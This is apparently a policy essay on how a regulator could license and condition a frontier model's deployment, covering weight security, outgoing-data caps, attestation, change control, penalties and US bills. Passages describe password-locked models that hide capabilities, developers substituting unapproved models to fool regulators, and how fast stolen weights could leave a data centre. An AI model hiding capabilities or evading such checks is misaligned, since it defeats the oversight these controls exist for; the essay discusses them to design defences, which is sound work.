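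Level 3 is the lowest sensible requirement for Model X. Level 2 doesn't protect against insiders, and a service with 200 copies of the weights in other people's buildings has many of them. The regulator should require level 4 if a stolen copy would give a hostile state something it could not easily build or download.

### Level 5 and public services

In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of a standard for the highest security level, level 5. They belong to a nonprofit task force that wants AI companies to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with up to $1 billion and techniques well ahead of public knowledge. Their design keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", each in a single building on a network with no outside connections. Only approved, digitally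 signed code may run there, and hardware limits how much data can leave.

That design would not suit Model X's chat service, because the public cannot reach any part of the network. The draft is mainly for a company that uses its best model to do its own AI research. It does not specify the size of the data cap.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built level 5 sites for running trained models, with strict internal partitions and one-way data links. It concludes that such sites "can be built today with proven technologies", whereas in 2024 RAND judged level 5 impossible for the time being. But the proposed sites would serve national security and emergency response, which is much easier than serving the public over the web. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, buildings and staff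 checks.

For now, a regulator that believes a model needs level 5 should not authorise a mass-market service for it. It could still allow a small number of users at a site built for the purpose.

### What companies and the EU Code promise

Some developers already tie security to capability. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended RAND's level 2 for a model that could significantly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Level 2 looks low for the weapons case because it does not cover insiders. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and early limits on outgoing data. It aimed these mainly at attackers not backed by a state, and did not claim to stop the most sophisticated insiders.

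Cloud companies promise to keep their own staff out of customers' data. Amazon has stated in its service terms since 2023 that its employees have no access to customers' content on its main type of rented server. Microsoft and Google rent out machines that keep data encrypted while accelerators process it. A regulator could make such protections conditions of the card.

As with attackers, the EU's Code of Practice leaves much of the detail to the developer. It lists measures such as encrypting stored weights, controlling access and screening for insider threats, but allows others that achieve the same objectives. Protection must last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The Code exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. This exemption would also make sense for a card, because guarding such a model would cost a lot and prevent little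 harm.

### How long a limit on outgoing data would hold

Model weights are large, so they take a long time to steal over a slow connection. Model X's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection's speed gives the minimum time needed to steal a full copy.

The developer can limit the connection's bandwidth only so far, because the connection must carry customers' answers. A stream of text at 200 characters a second takes about 1,600 bits a second, so 100,000 streams need 160 megabits a second.

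RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size, since a less precise or partial copy may still work well. The last column therefore shows the times for 200 gigabytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Text streams it could carry | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 6.25 million | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
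| 160 megabits a second | 100,000 | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 6,250 | 18.5 days | 44 hours |
| 25 kilobits a second | About 16 | 20 years | 2 years |

The bottom row comes from level 4, for which RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves the protected area each year to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For Model X that is 100 gigabytes. The model's answers alone would come to about 630 terabytes a year, or 315 times the size of the weights. Read literally, level 4 would limit a service with 100 million conversations a day to about 16 users at a time.

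The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and inexpensive, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Based on the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different connections. A researcher who studies the weights needs to take out very little data, so a tight cap would barely hinder the research. On the public service, a cap loose enough for customers would let a thief copy all the weights in about a day.

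The card should therefore set two limits on outgoing data. Answers to users would leave through a gateway that passes only text, at up to 160 megabits a second. All other outgoing data, including maintenance records and researchers' results, would share 25 kilobits a second. Because the three data centres hold the same weights, each limit should apply to all three combined. Images would need separate treatment, since a one-megabyte image takes as much capacity as 83 minutes of text.

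Hardware should enforce both limits, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot raise them. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this because the cap then holds even if nobody detects the theft.

But the limit on the public service only delays a thief. A thief who used the whole connection would cut off every customer, and staff would probably notice within minutes. At 1 per cent of the capacity, copying 2 terabytes would take 116 days and copying 200 gigabytes nearly 12. Few customers would notice anything wrong, so the developer has to look for signs of theft during that time.

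One good check is to compare the amount of text that Model X's computers have produced with the amount that the gateway has sent. If the gateway has sent more, something other than answers is leaving. The card could require the developer to detect a serious mismatch and close the connection within 15 minutes. Even at full speed, at most 18 gigabytes, or 0.9 per cent of the weights, could leave in that time. RAND thought it unclear whether 1 per cent of a model's weights would be of any use to a thief, though it warned that this could change. Smaller leaks need a check over a longer period, such as a comparison of weekly totals.

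None of these security measures stops a rival from training its own model on Model X's answers, because those answers are meant to leave the servers. The card's terms on monitoring and customers have to cover that risk.

### Encryption in use and proof from the hardware

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a drive or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing protects them while they are in use. The chip runs its calculations inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area closed to the operating system and to the data centre's own staff. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step in protecting weights.

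The sealed area protects the weights only if the developer sets it up correctly. RAND's conditions are that the sealed area creates the encryption key and never releases it, that it runs only code that auditors have checked and signed, and that this code can output only the model's answer. A card could copy these conditions almost word for word.

The developer also needs evidence that a distant machine is set up this way, which attestation provides. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it measures the software it has loaded and signs a report with that key. The developer's computers compare the report with a list of approved software, and let the chip decrypt the weights only if the two match. An inspector could check these reports for every accelerator that serves Model X, without trusting the company's description of its set-up. Attestation can also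 help prove that the served model is the approved one.

Current chips fall short of what level 5 needs. Thiergart and colleagues note that confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators partly depends on a separate processor in the same server for its protection. Commercial products are also not designed to resist physical attacks, so a site that uses confidential computing still needs guards and locked rooms.

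### People and inspections

Two-person access means no one acting alone can do anything dangerous to the weights. At level 3, RAND wants at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and several, including a senior executive, to approve each new full copy of the weights. It suggests allowing no more than 20 people to make such copies. At level 4, changes to the code that handles the weights would also be held for about 24 hours so that other staff have time to object.

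The card should apply these rules to copying, moving and exposing the weights, but not to stopping the model. If the duty officer needed a second signature to halt 10,000 agents, the developer could miss its ten-minute limit. An urgent security repair might also need an exception to the 24-hour wait, with a review afterwards.

Experts disagreed about how many people should have any access to the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, and others thought cutting it that far was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND proposes giving most researchers a restricted tool that can run experiments on the weights but not copy them. The card could then set a low limit on direct access without stopping much research.

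Staff checks should depend on what each person can access. RAND's level 3 includes background checks for all employees and rescreening every six months for those with access to the weights. Nationality is a poor substitute for such checks, as the June directive against Anthropic showed. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen people outside the United States to the same standard, or how much staff monitoring privacy laws in California and Illinois allow. They also doubt that private companies can vet people well enough for level 5 without government help.

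Inspectors should test the site as well as read its policies. At level 3, RAND recommends giving a skilled outside team the design, the code and an employee's login, and asking it to try to access the weights. At level 4, the developer would keep harmless test software running inside the protected area to check constantly whether it can reach the internet. For Model X, the regulator could place a dummy file beside the weights and have an authorised team try to remove it. The test would show how much of the file got out before anyone noticed, which is the figure the outgoing-data limit depends on.

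### Two ways to certify a site

*Certified Safe* would let the regulator either certify each data centre for a particular model, with requirements written for that case, or certify a centre in advance for any model up to a given security level. Salvador wrote both options for the sites where a company trains its model, then extended similar requirements to every place that stores or hosts the model, the logins that give staff access to it, and the code that interacts with it.

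Certifying data centres in advance is faster. If one of Model X's three data centres flooded, the developer could move to a fourth that already had a level 3 certificate. A cloud company with ten AI customers would also need one main inspection instead of ten. However, some requirements, such as the cap on outgoing data, depend on the model, so a general certificate can't set them. At 25 kilobits a second, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take 20 years, but copying out one a tenth of the size would take only two.

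The two routes work best together. The regulator would certify each site's building, guards, staff checks and hardware in advance. For each model, it would check the data limits, the list of people with access and the attestation records. The card would name the approved sites, and the regulator could add an already certified site within days. If later tests showed that Model X was more dangerous than expected, the regulator could raise the required security level, and the developer would have to stop using any site that didn't meet it.

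The certificate must come from someone other than the site's owner. Under the draft level 5 standard, the company's own security chief or site manager certifies the building, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question. No US public body is ready to take over certification. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) found that no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to data centres or leading the response to an attack on one.

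### Other companies' sites and sites abroad

When a cloud company owns the building, the developer still holds the card but controls only part of the security. The developer's contract with the cloud company should therefore give the regulator's inspectors the right to enter, require the company to report a suspected breach to the developer and the regulator at the same time, and forbid it to move the weights to another site. RAND would allow no outside service access to the weights at level 3. It suspected that standard cloud services could not meet level 4, though a more specialised one might. If Model X needed level 4, its developer might have to rent separate rooms or build its own.

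A site abroad adds problems that a contract can't solve. The regulator's inspectors have no right to enter a building in another country, and the government there may be able to order staff to hand over equipment. Serving from abroad also has benefits, including faster answers for users in that country and compliance with laws that require their personal data to stay there.

The card could allow a foreign site if the host government agrees to inspections, the site meets the same security level as domestic sites, and the encryption keys stay under the developer's control at home. Machines at the site would need fresh permission at short intervals, such as every hour, to keep using the weights. If the developer withheld permission, the machines would erase their working copy. This would work well against a dishonest local manager but less well against a government that seized the machines while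 they were running, because today's chips are not built to resist physical attack. The regulator should therefore keep its most dangerous models out of countries whose governments it does not trust, even if the site is certified.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends a security standard that starts with current best practice and rises in phases to protection against the most capable states. Governments could use it to set conditions for exports. A shared standard would also let regulators accept inspections from other countries, so an American regulator could, for example, accept a British inspector's report.

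### Smaller companies and smaller sites

Strict security levels favour the largest cloud companies. RAND's level 3 requires a security team of at least 24 people, or 5 per cent of the staff if that is more. For a company of 60, that would be 40 per cent of the workforce. Level 4 requires about 100 people. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can spread such costs over thousands of customers, and Google also sells models that compete with those of developers renting its machines.

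A small developer could rent space at a certified level 3 site and share much of the cost, so the objection is weaker at that level than it looks. It is strong at level 4, because few companies could offer such a site. The regulator can help by publishing its tests, certifying any company that passes them, and setting the level by how dangerous the model is, so that a firm with a less dangerous model doesn't pay for protection it doesn't need. Public money for security research, which both IAPS and Nevo want, would help most if smaller firms could use the results.

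The regulator should require the same protection at every site that holds the full weights, including small ones. RAND points out that one poorly protected copy is enough for a theft, however good the security is elsewhere. The same applies to backups and to the intermediate versions saved during training, which serve no customers and are easy to forget.

A hospital that wants Model X in its own building can usually connect to a certified site instead, which is safer because the hospital's server room never holds the weights. If it must keep patients' data on its own premises, it could run a smaller model whose theft would matter less. RAND's sealed device might one day let the hospital run Model X on site, but in 2024 RAND knew of no working example.

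## How should the card handle model changes and broken conditions?

A certified data centre protects any weights it holds, including ones the regulator has never examined. The developer of Model X might fine-tune it every few weeks and edit the surrounding software every day, so a month after approval the service could differ from the one the regulator tested. The card has to specify what the regulator approved, which changes the developer may make without further approval, and what happens if the developer breaks the terms.

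### What the approval covers

The weights are only one part of a service. The developer also writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions added to every conversation, and chooses the tools, the filters and the settings that control how much the answers vary. If the developer of Model X deleted the system prompt's instruction that agents ask before they spend money, the agents would be more dangerous even though the weights were the same.

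*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) defines a deployment by six elements: the model, the data used to train and run it, the actions it can take, the arrangements for human oversight, the technical controls, and the intended use. Together, these are a better unit of approval than the weights alone. The card for Model X could include a manifest listing the exact version of every component, including the fallback model. Any difference between the manifest and the running service would then count as a change.

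### Fingerprints and their limits

The regulator can identify each file in the manifest by its cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, a short number that a program calculates from the whole file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file is a one-page prompt or 2 terabytes of weights. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single bit of the file changes about half the fingerprint's bits. Nobody has published a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. At 2 gigabytes a second, a computer would need about 17 minutes to fingerprint Model X's weights.

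A matching fingerprint proves less than it seems to:

- It covers only the file that someone checked. The developer could leave the weights untouched and load a small file of adjustments, called an adapter, beside them.
- It reveals nothing about hidden behaviour. *Certified Safe* cites research on "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model until a user enters a password. The file is the same before and after.
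- It doesn't prove that the data centre is running that file.

A mismatched fingerprint is also hard to interpret. Developers often store weights less precisely so that the model runs more cheaply, and this changes the fingerprint completely even if the answers barely change. Replacing the whole model also changes the fingerprint completely.

### Checking the model in service

Salvador calls it "model substitution" when a company gets one model certified and serves another, and considers it one of the scheme's hardest enforcement problems. *Certified Safe* suggests hardware checks and compulsory model IDs like those on medical devices, but says it is unclear how well IDs would work against a company that wants to cheat.

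A company may design its product to cheat a regulator's tests. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions in laboratory tests but not on the road. Regulators found out in 2015, when an employee told them against instructions from supervisors.

Attestation reports from the chips are the best routine check on Model X. The regulator could add a test that doesn't rely on the chips:

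1. It sends requests through ordinary customer accounts and keeps the answers.
2. It obtains the developer's records of the settings and random numbers behind those answers.
3. It runs the same requests on a sealed copy of the approved version, kept at one of the approved data centres, and compares the results.

Rounding differences between chips can change a few words in an answer, so the regulator should check how probable each answer was under the approved version instead of demanding identical text. If an unapproved model handled one conversation in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 conversations would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of its answers. The test would miss a substitute that served only selected customers or the developer's own staff. To detect one, the regulator would depend on inspections and on reports from employees, whom Salvador wants whistleblower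 laws to protect.

### Notice, partial retest or new approval

American aviation rules classify a change by its effect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes to Type Certificates*, a minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. All other changes are major. The FAA can approve minor changes through an agreed method before it sees any data. For a major change, the applicant must supply the data and show that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules. Under the Code's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, the applicant needs a new certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again.

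Changes to AI models should also be judged by their effect, since one sentence in a system prompt can matter more than a thousand lines of code. But while an aircraft engineer can often calculate the effect of a heavier part, a developer usually has to test a fine-tuned model to find out what has changed. The card should therefore require at least a partial retest after every change to the weights.

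| Class | Examples for Model X | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A corrected spelling mistake in the system prompt; a stricter filter that stays within the limit on blocking harmless requests | Update the manifest and tell the regulator within 24 hours |
| Partial retest | Fine-tuning; less precise weights; a looser filter; a rewritten system prompt | Repeat the tests most likely to be affected and a random sample of the others, and send in the results before release |
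| New approval | A newly pretrained model; a tool that can move money; anything that invalidates an assumption in the safety case | Apply for a new or amended card and wait for the decision |

Anthropic's August change to Fable 5's biology filter would need a partial retest, because a looser filter may let through more harmful requests. But if the developer of Model X found a serious jailbreak, it could release a fix at once and finish the retest within, say, 72 hours. Salvador takes a similar approach to urgent repairs.

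Small changes can also add up. If each weekly update raised the rate of harmful answers by 2 per cent, a test might not detect any single increase, but after a year the rate would be 2.8 times as high. The developer should therefore compare every new version with both the previous version and the one the regulator first approved. The FAA likewise considers earlier design changes when it decides whether a new one is significant. It automatically treats a change as significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold, and the manufacturer must then generally meet the latest rules instead of older ones.

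This safeguard depends on how strictly the regulator applies it. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as a change to a design it first certified in 1967. Salvador notes that Boeing had persuaded the agency in 2014 to exempt the aircraft from one requirement.

The six-monthly capability tests can reopen the approval even if the developer has changed nothing. The card should list the results that can do this: a capability that crosses a danger threshold in the certification basis, a failed assumption in the safety case, or a safety score that worsens by more than the test's margin of error.

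### Changes made by other companies

Many changes will come from businesses that build products on Model X. Aviation handles this with the supplemental type certificate, which approves a major change to an existing design. The FAA's *Type Certification* (2005), an order for the agency's own staff, explains that anyone may apply, including a firm that did not help design the aircraft. Before approving a change, the FAA must complete the necessary tests and inspections, find that the data meet the rules, and find nothing that makes the changed aircraft unsafe. It relies heavily on inspections because the applicant rarely has the original design data.

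A company that sells hospital software could apply for a supplemental card to connect Model X to patients' records. It would test its own tools and filters, and the regulator would rely on the developer's existing evidence about the weights. A second company might get a supplemental card for a payment tool. A hospital that wanted both would need a further test of the combination, because an agent that can read private records and send money could be tricked into causing harm that neither tool allows alone. The FAA likewise won't combine two supplemental certificates without additional evidence that the result complies.

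Model X could change overnight without the knowledge of the businesses that use it, which does not usually happen with an aircraft. Each supplemental card should therefore name the versions it covers, and the developer should warn the businesses before it replaces any of those versions. Some updates would then take longer to reach those customers.

If every business that used Model X needed a supplemental card, the regulator would have thousands of cards to review. The campaign group ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a licence for applications built on approved models, granted automatically unless the application significantly upgrades the model's capabilities. That would remove most of the work, but the proposal gives no test for "significant". For Model X, the regulator could require a supplemental card only when a business fine-tunes the weights or adds a type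 of tool that the main card doesn't list.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer has made them. Congress wrote this method, the predetermined change control plan, into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how it should work for devices that use AI, and the FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts:

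- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer plans, and how the device should perform after each one.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can later release a change without a new application if it confirms that the change is in the plan's description and that it has followed the protocol, and then records the change. If the change is in the plan but the retrained model misses a pass mark, the manufacturer probably needs a new application. A change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary rules. Plans can also cover software that updates itself.

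The guidance is not binding, but under the law behind it, a manufacturer that departs from its plan will generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device. The FDA can then seek to seize the product or obtain a court order.

A plan for Model X could allow weekly fine-tuning against newly discovered jailbreaks. The protocol might require the new version to block at least 95 per cent of attacks of the new type and to do no worse than the approved version on the other safety tests. The developer would then release it to 1 per cent of users for a day and restore the old version if serious problems appeared. The regulator should hold some of the test questions itself. The FDA similarly wants test data to be independent of training data and generally to come from different sites.

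The medical precedent is weaker for a general-purpose model, because a device that looks for skin cancer has a narrow task and doctors can usually establish the right answer. Fine-tuning Model X to refuse questions about explosives might also make it worse at chemistry homework or more willing to help with fraud. A plan should therefore require broad tests even for narrow changes, and should never cover new tools or a newly pretrained model.

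### The case for an expiry date

Salvador rejects routine renewal because AI capabilities advance quickly. If a developer will replace a model within a year, a renewal process may waste everyone's time. FAA type certificates normally have no expiry date either, and periodic tests and inspections can reveal problems at any time.

However, old models often stay in use, as Fable 5's fallback model did. Attackers also have longer to study an old model, and its developer may have moved its best engineers to a newer one. With an expiry date, the developer has to show that the evidence still supports the permission, rather than the regulator having to find a reason to remove an outdated one.

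If cards must be renewed, a slow regulator could cut off a safe service by failing to process the paperwork, and a busy one might approve every application without reading it. American administrative law already addresses the delay. If the holder of a federal licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old licence remains valid until the agency decides.

On balance, a two-year term with that protection seems better than no term. Renewal could be based on the latest capability tests and incident reports, so the developer would not have to repeat the whole approval process. If the developer had already withdrawn Model X, the card would lapse.

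### Responses to a breach

The regulator needs milder responses in addition to the suspension, revocation and fines that Salvador proposes, because it may hesitate to suspend a service with 100 million conversations a day over a late report.

| Response | When it fits | Example for Model X | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction order | A limited breach with no immediate danger | The monitors miss their required detection rate | The developer passes a repeat test by a set date |
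| Narrowed scope | One use is unsafe or the developer cannot control it | Agents lose web access, but conversations continue | The regulator approves new evidence for that use |
| Suspension | A serious danger, or a failure to obey a correction order | All agents stop until the developer repairs the controls | The developer meets written conditions |
| Revocation | Deliberate deception, or a danger that the developer cannot fix | The developer served a substitute model | The developer must apply for a new card |
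| Fine | The developer profited from a breach or concealed it | It ran 20,000 agents instead of 10,000 | The developer pays; any other order remains in force |

A fine has to exceed what the developer can expect to gain. Suppose the extra 10,000 agents earned $2 million a day in profit for 30 days, or $60 million. If the regulator caught only one such breach in four, the fine would have to be more than $240 million to make the average breach unprofitable. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be a minor business expense. The regulator could reduce the fine for a developer that promptly reported its own breach, so that reporting a breach cost less than hiding it.

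Revoking the card must not cancel its security terms, because the developer would still have weights worth stealing. Those terms should apply until the developer securely deletes every copy of the weights. ControlAI would let the regulator delete a law-breaking company's AI systems and pursue the company criminally. Prosecution may be right for deliberate deception, but deletion should wait until the investigation is over.

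American law already requires an agency, normally, to give the holder of a federal licence written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before it begins proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence. The exceptions are wilful breaches and cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

The card's appeal terms could keep an emergency order in force during an appeal but require an independent technical panel to review it within ten days. Fines and non-urgent revocations would take effect only after the panel had decided. Either side could then go to court. Customers should also be able to submit evidence, since a hospital, for example, may know more than the regulator or the developer about the harm a suspension would cause.

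### Permits that software can read

Some conditions, such as a maximum number of agents, are simple enough for software to enforce. In two recent proposals, permits are written in a form that software can check.

Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, describes a structured file with ten sections:

- details of the card, such as its version and dates;
- the scope of the deployment;
- the laws and policies that apply;
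- controls;
- obligations;
- monitoring;
- performance thresholds;
- change management;
- links to outside standards;
- references.

Each control specifies who is acting, the action, its target and the conditions that apply. The result must be "allow", "deny" or "require escalation", which means asking a person. Before deployment, a program checks the control file's format, and the company stores the file's version and fingerprint in a registry. Any edit creates a new version that needs approval.

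In one example, an agent that makes bank payments may pay an existing payee up to 2,000 if the customer has passed an identity check and the risk score is below 0.70, among other conditions. It must ask a person about a payment of 1,000 or more to a new payee, and it may never pay someone on a sanctions list.

Under the printed rules, a low-risk payment of 500 to a new payee does not meet the conditions for "allow", "require escalation" or "deny". Mavračić prints only selected rules, so another may cover this payment, but none of the automatic checks in the paper tests for cases that no rule covers. A deployment card in this format would need a final rule that denies everything not expressly allowed, which is also Salvador's principle.

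Mavračić expects agents to read and enforce their own cards, although separate software can do it too. For Model X, separate software should make the final decision, as with the agents' other limits.

Saparning's AI Deployment Authorisation Score is closer to a regulator's permit. It rates a deployment from 0 to 100 on Risk, Alignment, Externality, Control and Auditability. Externality means effects on third parties, such as discrimination or lost jobs. The regulator sets thresholds for each country and field, and by default approves a deployment only if every score is high enough. An approved system gets a digitally signed certificate with its permitted scope, any conditions, an expiry date and the fingerprint of the evidence. Regulators, insurers and customers can check online whether the certificate is still valid.

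As written, the scoring rule is wrong. Saparning defines Risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a dangerous system should score high, but a system also needs a high score to be approved. Externality has the same flaw because it measures the size of effects on others. The table applies the rule to two invented systems, with a threshold of 70 for every score.

| | Safe system | Dangerous system |
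|---|---|---|
| Risk | 5 | 95 |
| Externality | 10 | 90 |
| Alignment | 90 | 90 |
| Control | 90 | 90 |
| Auditability | 85 | 85 |
| Lowest score, as written | 5: denied | 85: approved |
| Lowest score with Risk and Externality subtracted from 100 | 85: approved | 5: denied |

The rule works only if both scales are reversed. The reversal is probably intended, because a later passage in Saparning describes a Risk score that falls below its threshold as a reason for suspension.

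With the scales corrected, the lowest-score rule has an advantage over an average, because a developer could not use excellent record-keeping to make up for a broken shutdown system. But the rule also magnifies the effect of measurement errors. A safe system with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tests would have only a 77 per cent chance of passing them all. For safety-critical uses, Saparning is stricter and requires the lower end of each score's margin of error to pass, so a Control score of 75, give or take 8, would fail a threshold of 70. None of the five scores measures benefits, so the same thresholds apply to a system that saves lives and one that writes advertisements, unless the regulator sets different ones.

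Both designs are proposals. Mavračić tested the format on banking, medical triage and military planning examples written for the paper, and reports no live use. Saparning reports no trial.

The most useful idea for Model X is the signed certificate with a current status. Software at each data centre could check the certificate every hour and block attempts to start more than 10,000 agents or load a file with the wrong fingerprint. Conditions that require judgement, such as deciding whether a change invalidates the safety case, should stay in ordinary language. If the certificate and the written text conflict, the written text should prevail, and the developer should follow the stricter reading until the regulator corrects the error.

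## Could a regulator write and enforce such a card?

A card can limit Model X to 10,000 agents only if a law makes the limit binding, and no American agency has the power to issue such a card. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly rejected mandatory licensing and preclearance, as the law firm Akin notes in *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The government still holds models back. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". With a card, developers would at least know the criteria.

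### A veto is not enough

Suppose a regulator finds Model X safe to use in conversations but not as an agent. If the regulator can only block or allow a release, it must block both uses or allow both. It could threaten to block the model unless the developer promised to hold back the agents, but it might have no way to enforce that promise, and the public might never see it. If the regulator could attach conditions to its approval, it could allow conversations and forbid agents in the same document.

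Congress would have to spell out the regulator's power to set permit conditions. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A regulator authorised only to "block" models might therefore lose in court if it tried to cap the number of agents. It would also need express powers to change the conditions later, inspect the developer and penalise a breach.

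### The proposals in Congress

The most detailed list of possible conditions is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency, restrict a model for particular people, purposes or channels of access, and make the restriction depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. Each order would have to name the model, describe the restrictions, set a timetable for compliance and state the criteria for lifting it. An official could write most of a deployment card in those terms.

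However, the Secretary could use this power only against an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Secretary could not use it if Model X's agents were stealing a total of $50 million in small sums from thousands of people. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final order after another 90, so the restrictions would last about four and a half months unless the Secretary renewed them.

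An order could be hard to renew if its restriction worked, because the Secretary would need a new finding that the deployment presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose an order made the developer add a filter to Model X, and the filter removed the danger. Read literally, the bill might not let the Secretary renew the order, even if the developer planned to remove the filter the next day. The rule for lifting an order early is better drafted, because it depends on whether the danger would exist without the order.

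Outside emergencies, the July text relies mainly on licensed verifiers. A verifier recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the government could see a lot but act only on large events. The November revision reportedly adds correction orders. If officials can issue these orders before an emergency and keep them in force, the orders would be the closest thing in Congress to the conditions on a card.

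The July text would also stop states from issuing their own cards. It would bar new state duties on the outside assessment of frontier developers, which it defines to include any requirement to get approval before releasing a model. This matters because California published recommendations in November for baseline standards set by the state, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

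The proposed SAFE AI Act would let states adopt protections stronger than its own, and these might include a deployment card. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling". At federal level, the sponsors promise safety frameworks, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". They are still seeking advice on the bill's text.

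Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that under the bill the government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

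Anthropic's leaked draft would give the government the least room to act. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A judge in Washington would decide whether to block the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

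A judge would be a safeguard against another order like the June directive, which reached Anthropic with hardly any stated facts. But Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has since promised to revise the draft. A court is also poorly placed to choose a monitor's false-alarm rate or adjust it every few months.

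Other bills focus on access and planning. Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would make developers give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for failing to comply, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Opponents have blocked a bill that would give an AI Safety Board 45 days of access before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, summarised by Congress.wiki, would require a plan that recommends certification procedures and licensing requirements.

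| Proposal | Main power over a model | Could officials attach conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders | Yes, but only in an emergency and for a limited time; correction orders may go further |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Emergency authority to stop a model | Unclear until the sponsors publish the text |
| Senate talks | Blocking unsafe releases | Not among the reported terms |
| Anthropic's draft | Blocking on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Not among the reported terms |
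| Secure A.I. Development Act | Access 21 days before release | Access alone does not include this power |
| AI Safety Board bill (blocked) | Access 45 days before release | Access alone does not include this power |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | A plan for certification and licensing | Perhaps later, if Congress adopts such a plan |

The quickest way to create a card would be to let a regulator impose the restrictions listed in the FRONTIER Act as part of an ordinary approval. A law allowing this would have to refer expressly to the bill's emergency section, which is otherwise the only way federal officials may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

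### Salvador's five difficulties

A regulator with the right powers might still be unable to use them well. *Certified Safe* lists five major difficulties:

1. Companies may deploy models without permission, for example internally.
2. The regulator has to write a list of requirements that is specific, testable and complete enough to show that a model is ready for release.
3. Someone has to design reliable experiments to show that a model meets each requirement.
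4. A threshold based on computing may fail to separate dangerous models from safe ones.
5. The process may burden companies so much that American innovation suffers.

Critics of approval regulation add that large companies may capture the regulator, that foreign models would escape it, and that a card could make people trust a model too much. The threshold problem has changed more than the others since 2024.

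### The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. These models would have left Salvador's process in its first phase, with no tests by the regulator and no card.

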